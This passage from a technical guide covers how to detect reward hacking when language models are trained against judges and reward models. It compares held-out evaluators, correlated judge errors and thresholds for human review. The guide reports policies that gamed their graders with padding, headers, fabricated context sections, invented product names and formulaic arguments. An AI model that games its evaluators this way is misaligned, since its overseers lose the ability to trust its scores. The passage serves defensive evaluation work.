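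The clean score was part of the reward, so it was not a held-out evaluator, but it still flattened or fell once the bonus became an easier source of reward. Some separate benchmarks confirmed the damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praise policy trained for instruction following scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 for the one trained without a flaw. An evaluator that rewards the trick, or that tests something else, will miss the problem even if it was not used in training.

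Reading the logs can help where held-out scores are scarce. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that saw the prompts, rubrics, outputs and training scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. It compared early outputs with late ones, then narrowed down where they changed. Its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and off by 82 in the sixth, where the start was vague. Monitors that examined each step in isolation found no hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate.

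Mahmoud and colleagues found another signal, in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the policy assigned to those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

gap = average log p(answer | question) − average log p(answer | question and rubric)

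The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same thing without the rubric as it would with it. With the strong training judges, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but with the weak ones it stalled or reversed midway. In all four runs, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's best score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint.

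The method needs only the rubric and access to the policy's probabilities, not an outside judge. It shows when to stop training but not which answers are bad. Because it measures progress towards the rubric, it doesn't help if the rubric itself is flawed.

### When both judges share a rubric

In the comparisons so far, the training judge and the held-out judge usually graded by the same rubric. Neither would then penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical run with the strong training judge, where the reward and the panel's score had stayed close throughout. The three panel models compared answers from the final checkpoint with answers from the base model, the policy before this training, on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained checkpoint on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when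 they did not.

Without the rubric, the judges also graded each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, plausibly because it learned to include more of what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include far more easily than every way it might mislead or ramble.

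The judges without the rubric still had instructions to count false claims, mark down padding and prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. These are exactly the faults the rubric neglected, so milder instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. On HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults, the overall grade fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 here. Even so, adding judges would not have exposed the problem if all of them had used the training rubric, so at least one held-out evaluator should grade without it.

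### New questions with the old judge

A team can make a similar mistake by testing on new questions but keeping the same judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that came up by accident during a comparison of four reward mixtures on each of four models. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each answer with the reference answer. It also graded the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training.

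At around step 400, the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct jumped from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump. Su then checked answers to a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training. GPT-4o judged 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the share measured during training. The figures for the untrained model were 5.3% and 8.0%, so the policy had not become more accurate. It had learned to write longer answers with headers, bullet points and fabricated "Key context" sections.

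Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA answers five more times. The share judged correct stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the items received the same grade every time. Repeated grading can rule out random noise, but here the grader's bias persisted across the runs.

To test whether formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add structure to the models' answers without changing their content, then grade them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the score of a model trained on a mixture of rewards rose from 4.7% to 16.7%. The hacked model's score also rose, from 31.3% to 41.3%, although the post describes it as barely moving. In a second test, where a newer model did the reformatting, the untrained model's score rose to 20.0% and the hacked model's fell slightly to 30.0%. This second result fits Su's explanation that the policy had already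 found the format the judge scored highest.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4o favours structured answers. They are less conclusive about how much of the hacked score came from format, because a rewriting model can add facts that weren't in the original answers. Checking the rewritten answers against the references would have made the test stronger.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since. But the new judge still grades both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit it would look good on both. The original failure was also rare. Twelve of the 16 runs included rewards from the HotpotQA judge, and one of them went wrong. At that rate, another 12 runs would have about a 35% chance of all staying clean even without a fix, so the lack of new cases is weak evidence that the shorter prompt works. Searching answers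 for the reference text exposed the first failure, takes almost no compute, and could have continued as the held-out check.

### What averages conceal

The sharp jump in Su's curve was easy to see, but an average can hide smaller failures, as the totals did for checkpoints A and B. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) therefore followed individual prompts from one checkpoint to the next and recorded whether each score rose or fell. The table lists the labels for these changes, with counts from the most aggressive setting, in which reinforcement learning had no penalty for drifting from the original model.

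| Reward model's score | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Cases (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 10 |
| Only one of the two scores changed | | Mixed or ambiguous | 126 |

A second judge graded the same answers, and Abahana separately flagged cases in which the two judges' grades moved in opposite directions. A tax software prompt from a related run shows what the hacking label can capture. The earlier answer recommended H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward model's score rose, but the judges' grades fell from 6 and 7 out of 10 to 2 and 4.

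The hacking rate of 14.45% (37 of 256) was the highest of any setting. In 3 of 12 settings, average scores showed no hacking between any two checkpoints, even though individual prompts did. In the aggressive setting, for example, the average reward fell and the judge's average score rose between steps 600 and 1,000, which is the opposite of hacking, yet 12 of the 64 prompts fitted the hacking pattern.

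The evidence is thin, however. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and there were only 64 prompts. The 95% interval is 10% to 19% for the hacking rate and 0% to 50% for the share of settings in which averages hid hacking. Abahana also graded each answer once and counted any movement above 0.00000001 as a change. Raising that threshold to 0.2 reduced the hacking cases across all settings from 127 to 86 and removed all four cases in the checkpoint averages.

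The counts in the table are also close to what two unrelated scores would produce. Both scores moved in 120 cases. The reward rose in 63 of these and the judge's score fell in 64, so if the movements were unrelated, the hacking row would have about 34 cases (63 × 64 / 120). It had 37. Abahana fitted a model to predict which prompts would show hacking next, and its strongest predictor was a high previous grade from the judge. Noise alone could produce that too, since an unusually high grade is likely to be followed by a lower one.

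The labels are still useful for organising the records. A team that uses them should count a case only when the change is large enough to matter, and should compare the number of hacking cases with the number expected if the two scores moved independently. Any excess is evidence of hacking, but the individual cases are worth reading even if there is none.

### What to plot and what to keep

To compare the two scores, a team can grade answers to a fixed set of test prompts on a schedule. Mahmoud and colleagues' runs lasted about 475 steps, so grading 300 answers every 25 steps took only 19 rounds per run. The schedule should include the starting model to give the team a baseline for both scores. The held-out judge's version and instructions must stay the same throughout, because changing either can shift its scores even when the policy hasn't changed.

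The plot should show both scores for every checkpoint, with their margins of error. On 300 prompts, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 2-point dip at one checkpoint means little. The warning sign is an optimised score that keeps rising over several checkpoints while the held-out score stays flat or falls. A flat held-out score is more ambiguous than a falling one, because the judge may be unable to detect a real improvement, and reviewers have to read the answers to find out.

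When the two scores diverge, the team can only see how the answers changed if it has kept them. For each prompt and checkpoint, the team should record the full output and both scores, broken down by criterion if there is a rubric. It can then find the prompts on which the optimised score rose and the held-out score fell, and compare each answer with the one from before the split. Invented product names or a sudden increase in headers are much easier to spot side by side.

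If the team also uses the plot to choose which checkpoint to release, the judge is no longer held out, and the reported score has to come from another evaluator.

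## Choose evaluators that make different mistakes

A team can choose a held-out evaluator from dozens of capable models, or use several at once. Extra evaluators help only to the extent that they make mistakes on different outputs.

### Counting effective votes

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much a set of overlapping opinions is worth. Suppose k judges have errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. Averaging the judges multiplies the error variance by (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k, whereas averaging n independent judges would multiply it by 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

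effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If φ is 0, k judges count as k votes, and if φ is 1, they count as one. For any φ above 0, they count as at most 1/φ votes, however many judges the team adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

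9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

Five of these judges would already give 1.96 votes, and an unlimited number would give only 2.6.

The raw counts show the same overlap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, which leaves 29 unanimous errors. On the other 22 of the 51 items, the judges split between two wrong labels, so a check for disagreement would have flagged them. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of error, but unanimity among these nine judges is much weaker evidence that a label is right than it would be among independent judges.

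Kohli also compared the panel with its best member and with a simulation in which each judge kept its error rate but made errors independently of the others. Two of the other datasets use similar language tasks, and the task in RewardBench is to pick the better of two answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
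| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on all four. Picking the best judge from the same results used to measure its accuracy would inflate that accuracy by only a point or two, far less than its 6.5-point lead on SNLI. More sophisticated voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation. Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters worse, raising φ to 0.456.

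The panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity is not the main explanation for these errors. Some of them may still be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

Using many more judges changes little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three language tasks and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The count depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. When the target was the full spread of human opinion on each item, the same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 human labels.

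Li and colleagues also found that replacing some of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones can improve a panel. They started with the top five or seven judges and replaced at most two. The best swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The small gains in accuracy may be partly winner's curse, because the researchers chose and scored the swaps on the same items.

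### When a panel helps

Earlier results for panels were more favourable. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The panel cost at most a seventh as much as GPT-4. On one set of factual questions, it also agreed with people more closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.763 compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

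These results are compatible with Kohli's because GPT-4 was not the best judge available. Haiku alone scored 0.749 on the same questions, and GPT-4 did much better, at 0.725, when its prompt told it not to overthink. The panel beat its best member by 0.906 to 0.902 on a second set of questions and lost by 0.867 to 0.873 on a third. The judges compared each response with a reference answer, which is far easier than judging a response unaided. The panel had a clearer advantage at ranking whole models. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.917 with a public leaderboard, compared with 0.883 for its best members.

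Voting cancels out the quirks of individual judges, so a panel usually beats its typical member. But if one judge is much better than the rest, voting dilutes its judgment. A panel can also beat all its members even when they make many of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, got only about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. A team without human labels cannot tell which judge is best, so a small mixed panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of picking a bad one. But the team should not treat the panel's agreement as several independent confirmations.

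Choosing judges from different families reduces the overlap in their errors, but the size of the reduction varies. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's main test, the correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) may explain why, as it reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually accurate. Two highly accurate judges from different companies may therefore work less well together than their individual accuracy suggests.

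### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had run into the same limit with reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger "gold" model stood in for people. The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

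With best-of-n, the two cautious rules kept the gold score from falling even at n = 12,500, while under the plain average it still fell if a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original policy to prevent a fall. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

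Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. Reward models built on the same pretrained copy as the selector also overrated its choices, while those built on other copies scored them markedly lower.

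Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to misjudge the same unfamiliar outputs, because what they learned in pretraining affects how they treat outputs unlike their preference data. This explains why an ensemble with different pretraining did better on a summarisation task than one with different fine-tuning seeds. Answers chosen by the first ensemble beat the original policy's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second and 85.3% for the average single model.

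Even pretraining the reward models differently didn't remove the errors that came from the preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the more diverse ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every model in the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

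Of the two evaluators, PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. It is a general language model that was not trained on the ensemble's preference data, while the other evaluator was a larger reward model trained on that data. A held-out evaluator trained on the same human comparisons as the reward model will tend to make the same mistakes, even if it is bigger and better.

Newer judges have not solved the problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths problems, rewarding it when evaluators considered the answer correct. When Qwen was its own evaluator, accuracy rose above 90% at first, but in a longer run it collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Averaging the verdicts of four models from different developers (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. The policy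 had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

A small amount of independent evidence worked better than three additional judgments. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy remained stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved a result that explains both the successes and the failures. As an ensemble of n reward models from the same training process grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the quality of one trained on r̄, the average that infinitely many such models would approach. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward r\*, the models are unbiased on average and a large ensemble gives the right policy. If the models share a bias, r̄ includes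 it, and adding models only brings the policy closer to one trained on that biased average. Teams can therefore rely on a larger ensemble to give the right policy only if they can justify assuming no shared bias, and human preference data that favours long answers already violates that assumption.

### Judges that favour their own family

Some shared mistakes depend on who wrote the answer. These are hard to measure, because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared answers from the same four families, though no judge graded its own output. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than it supported the other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the best by the panel's overall verdicts, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

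They therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers:

own-family lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, so the lift was 7.6 points. The lift was 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Yi and 3.4 for Llama. The simpler comparison had made Yi look unbiased, because Yi's weak answers hid its judge's preference for them. Familiarity may partly explain the lift, since judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

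Other tests disagree about how general the effect is. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no own-family preference in any of three families after similar adjustments. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends the finding beyond families. It found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes are becoming more alike as models improve.

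A judge's bias toward its own model family matters most when a team compares models from different developers. In the invented example, checkpoints A and B come from the same policy, so a judge from that policy's model family would probably favour both about equally. Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are a greater danger for the team in this example.

### What makes a judge exploitable

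Two judges with equal accuracy can pose very different risks, depending on whether they tend to accept bad outputs or reject good ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features. The model being trained had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible for it. A program could work out the right features exactly, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation even when they trained the model with a flawed verifier.

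One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and didn't penalize extra ones. The policy learned to add unnecessary features, and in one late example it cited eight when three mattered. On new cases, the verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

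Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. For the same amount of selection error reaching the training updates, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Overrating moves the policy towards bad habits, while underrating mostly wastes good examples. The direction of the effect was the same in a second implementation, but its size is uncertain, since the ratio there was 3.2 with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Verifiers that score too low can also do harm. The noisiest one scored too low on average, and its policy still ended at 0.641, about as bad as the padding runs. Verifiers that gave the wrong scores but mostly the right ranking did little or no harm.

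The same asymmetry applies to a held-out judge, which is not used to train the policy. If the judge wrongly rejects an output that the reward model accepts, a person can review the disagreement and correct the mistake, which takes some time. But if both accept a hacked output, the hack passes unless the random audit catches it.

A judge's ability matters too, and some researchers have argued that the important factor is how far it exceeds the policy's ability. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school maths with several judges, in 12 combinations, without showing the judges reference answers. Wang measured each judge's ability by how reliably it scored right answers above wrong ones before training. The measure of hacking was how much the judge's false-positive rate then rose, as a share of the maximum possible rise.

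Better judges were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between ability and hacking. The correlation between hacking and the gap between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could have been zero. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations of judge and policy were too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap. The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one combination, so the experiment provides little evidence about a strong policy with a much weaker judge.

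A judge's size was a poor predictor of how well it resisted hacking. With the same policy, hacking levelled off at 0.37 for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, 0.67 for a Llama judge with 8 billion and 0.85 for an OLMo judge with 7 billion. Even the Qwen judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, an error that checking the sum with a calculator would have caught.

### A selection procedure

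The first thing to vary is the evidence each evaluator uses. If the reward model judges how an answer reads, a good held-out evaluator might run tests, compare the answer with a reference or check claims against a source document. If the training reward already comes from tests or a rubric, an overall judgment made without the rubric can catch faults that the tests or rubric miss. Changing the type of model is not enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper class of grading model and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors made by the main model of that class.

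The team should choose a judge from a different model family than the reward model, and preferably from a different family than the policy too. It should check which base model each evaluator started from, because two products with different names can share one. It should also rule out evaluators trained on the reward model's preference data. Training the two on separate parts of one dataset doesn't fully solve this, since the same annotators and instructions may have produced both parts.

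These rules narrow the field, but only human-labelled cases can show how far the remaining candidates' errors overlap with the reward model's. The cases should include outputs from a late checkpoint, because evaluators that look alike on ordinary outputs can differ on optimised ones. Suppose people have labelled 200 pairs of answers, and the reward model chose the wrong answer in 40. The team is considering two judges, X and Y (the numbers are invented):

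| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 200 pairs | 30 | 40 |
| Errors shared with the reward model | 20 | 10 |
| Reward-model errors it exposes | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Disagreements for people to review | 30 | 60 |
| φ with the reward model | 0.49 | 0.06 |

For two evaluators, φ is

(both wrong × both right − only the first wrong × only the second wrong) / √(first wrong × first right × second wrong × second right)

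For judge X, this is (20 × 150 − 20 × 10) / √(40 × 160 × 30 × 170), or 0.49. X is more accurate, but Y exposes 50% more errors and requires twice as many reviews. A team that can do the extra reviews should choose Y.

With only 40 reward-model errors, each judge's exposure rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so small differences between judges mean little. A team that tests many judges and keeps the one with the least overlap should measure that judge's overlap again on new cases, because the winner's curse tends to make the first measurement too low.

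A judge's raw agreement with people can be misleading. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges recommends using measures that correct for chance, repeating scoring to test stability, and using at least two different models. For this safeguard, the team should record the false-positive rate separately.

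Finally, the team should test each candidate for four common biases. A bias matters most if the reward model has it too, so the first three tests are worth running on the reward model as well.

- **Length.** Pad some answers with repetition that adds nothing, and see whether their scores rise.
- **Order.** Show each pair both ways round. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed. Counting a reversed verdict as a tie removes the bias towards one position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had.
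- **Format.** Add headers and bullet points without changing the content, as Su did, and check that the rewrite added no facts.
- **Own family.** Compare the judge's support for its own family's answers with other judges' support for the same answers. Hiding the names is not a substitute for this test.

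## Set the rule for sending a case to a human

Once a team has chosen a held-out evaluator, it needs a rule for which cases people will review. It should write the rule down before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a threshold that leaves out inconvenient cases.

### What counts as a disagreement

The definition depends on what the evaluators produce.

- **A choice between two answers.** The evaluators disagree if they choose opposite answers. If the judge's choice changes when the answers swap places, the team should count the case as a tie, which neither confirms nor contradicts the reward model.
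- **A pass or a fail.** The evaluators disagree if one passes the output and the other fails it. A reward model only gives a number, so the team has to choose a pass mark for it. The team can do this with a *calibration set*, human-labelled cases that it uses to set thresholds and keeps apart from the cases under evaluation.
- **A score.** The evaluators disagree if their scores differ by more than a set amount on a common scale.

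Raw scores from a judge and a reward model have no common scale. Suppose a judge gives an answer 7 out of 10 and a reward model gives it 2.3, a gap of 4.7. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every reward-model score would leave all its predictions unchanged but change the gap to −0.3. This arbitrary constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since the training pairs only compare answers to the same prompt. Judge grades are ordered labels, and the steps between them may not be equal. If a judge gives nearly every answer a 7 or an 8, the step between those two grades may mean more than the step from 3 to 4.

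For pairs, the natural common scale is the probability that answer A is better. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this directly for a reward model. For a judge that returns probabilities, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, average over the two orders:

P(A better) = ½ × [P(first answer better, A shown first) + 1 − P(first answer better, B shown first)]

If the reward model puts this probability at 88% and the judge puts it at 35%, the gap is 53 points.

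For single outputs, the team can use the calibration set to convert each score into the share of similarly scored outputs that people accept. Suppose an output scores 2.3 from the reward model and 7 from the judge. If people accept 85% of outputs with about that reward model score and 60% of those with that judge grade, the gap is 25 percentage points. Before fitting the conversion, the team can remove the arbitrary constant by subtracting the reward model's score for a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The team should fit the conversion on the starting model's outputs and then keep it fixed. Ranking each new checkpoint's outputs only against one another would hide a general rise in the reward model's scores.

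### Which evaluator approved the output

A team should record the direction of each disagreement as well as its size. If the optimised evaluator approves an output that the held-out one rejects, the case fits the pattern of reward hacking, because training rewards whatever the optimised evaluator approves. Training does not encourage the opposite disagreement, which more often comes from an ordinary error by one of the evaluators.

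In the invented comparison of checkpoints A and B, only the reward model preferred B on 220 prompts, and only the judge preferred B on 80. If the team cannot review all 300, it should review a larger share of the 220 than of the 80, but still include a random sample of the 80. Reviewing only the 220 would bias the result against B, because the reward model already counts those prompts as wins for B. Review could only remove those wins, and any wins among the 80 would go uncounted.

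### A precedent in essay scoring

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate school admissions, has used a disagreement rule on a large scale. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how one person and a program called e-rater each scored every essay. If the two scores were close, ETS used only the human score. If not, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged only the two human scores, adding another reader if those differed by more than a point. An earlier report, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012), gives the gap that triggered a second reading as 0.5 on the six-point scale. ETS could subtract one score from the other because it built e-rater to predict human scores on that same scale.

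In *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores*, Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) tested the idea on 5,950 people who had taken the writing section twice. They compared the results of scoring methods applied to one sitting with the score from the other, which was based on at least four human ratings.

| Scoring method | Within half a point of the reference | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person per essay | 72.9% | 92.5% |
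| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people per essay | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person averaged with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The check triggered a second reading about 15% of the time, yet it gained 70% of the benefit of always having two readers, on the half-point measure. Averaging in the machine's score did slightly better. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, later argued for combining the scores.

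That advantage holds only if nobody writes to please the scoring program. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes an attempt to fool an early version of e-rater with a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. E-rater gave it the highest possible score, and human raters gave it the lowest. ETS fixed that flaw, but *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) reports that e-rater scores AI-generated essays higher than people do, because the essays are polished but not always well reasoned. Combining the machine and human scores would carry part of that inflation into the final score, while using the machine score as a check would only send the essay to another reader.

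A flawed checker therefore mostly adds reading time. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the program. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, and agreement with all-human scoring increased.

The precedent is reassuring about disagreement rules, but less so about agreement between machines, because a person read every GRE essay at least once.

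### Set a threshold from human labels

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that accepts a judge's verdict only if the judge's confidence is above a threshold set using human labels. A team using this method knows how many errors it will accept, which it can't know from a fixed gap such as half a point.

1. **Label a calibration set.** People judge a sample of pairs, and the majority's choice counts as correct. The main experiments used 500 pairs.
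2. **Give every verdict a confidence score.** The probability a model assigned to its choice was too high, and so was the confidence it stated when asked. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with example choices from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo judging summaries, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 20 percentage points to 4.
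3. **Choose the limits.** Suppose the team wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to disagree with people, and wants the method to deliver this at least 90% of the time.
4. **Start with a strict threshold.** Count the n verdicts that clear it and the k of those that disagree with people. Then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ 10%.
5. **Relax the threshold in small steps.** Stop as soon as the bound exceeds the error limit, and keep the last threshold that passed.

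Suppose 200 verdicts clear a threshold and 12 of them disagree with people, an observed error rate of 6%. If the true rate were 8.8%, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer errors about 10% of the time, so the upper bound is 8.8% and the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is only 7.5%, but the bound is 10.5% and the threshold fails. A threshold can pass with at most 14 disagreements in 200, which gives a bound of 9.9%.

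A full search might look like this, with invented counts from 500 labelled cases:

| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements with people | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 8.2% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 140 | 7 | 5.0% | 8.3% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 270 | 24 | 8.9% | 11.5% | Fail |

The team would accept verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.85 and send the other 60% of cases to people. The search has to start at a threshold that at least 22 cases meet, because with fewer cases the bound stays above 10% even if every verdict is correct.

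Testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to lax, limits the winner's curse, the risk of choosing a threshold that did well on the calibration set only by luck. To end on a threshold with a true error rate above 10%, the search must pass the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as judges. A case went to the next model if the previous one was not confident enough, and received no verdict if none was. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the method accepted verdicts on 55.7% of cases, and those verdicts reached 90% agreement with people in 90.8% of runs. When they used GPT-4-turbo alone and chose the threshold by its observed error rate, without the upper bound, they accepted verdicts on 57.7% of cases but reached 90% agreement in only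 47.5% of runs.

These judges are far behind those of late 2026, so the coverage figure is a poor guide to what a team would get today. The method works with any judge and any confidence score for which errors tend to become more common as confidence falls, so it is easy to add a second evaluator. The team can assign zero confidence to every case where the reward model and the judge disagree, then calibrate on the rest. People then review all the disagreements, as well as the agreements about which the judge is unsure.

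Reviewers should expect difficult cases. In a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the method accepted, compared with 81.5% on cases it left undecided.

The error limit also needs to suit the question. It applies to the error rate across all accepted verdicts, so a judge could miss every hack and still meet a 10% limit if only 3% of the accepted outputs were hacked. A team looking for rare hacks, or comparing two checkpoints that differ by a few points, needs a much lower limit and therefore more labels.

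### Optimisation makes the calibration set out of date

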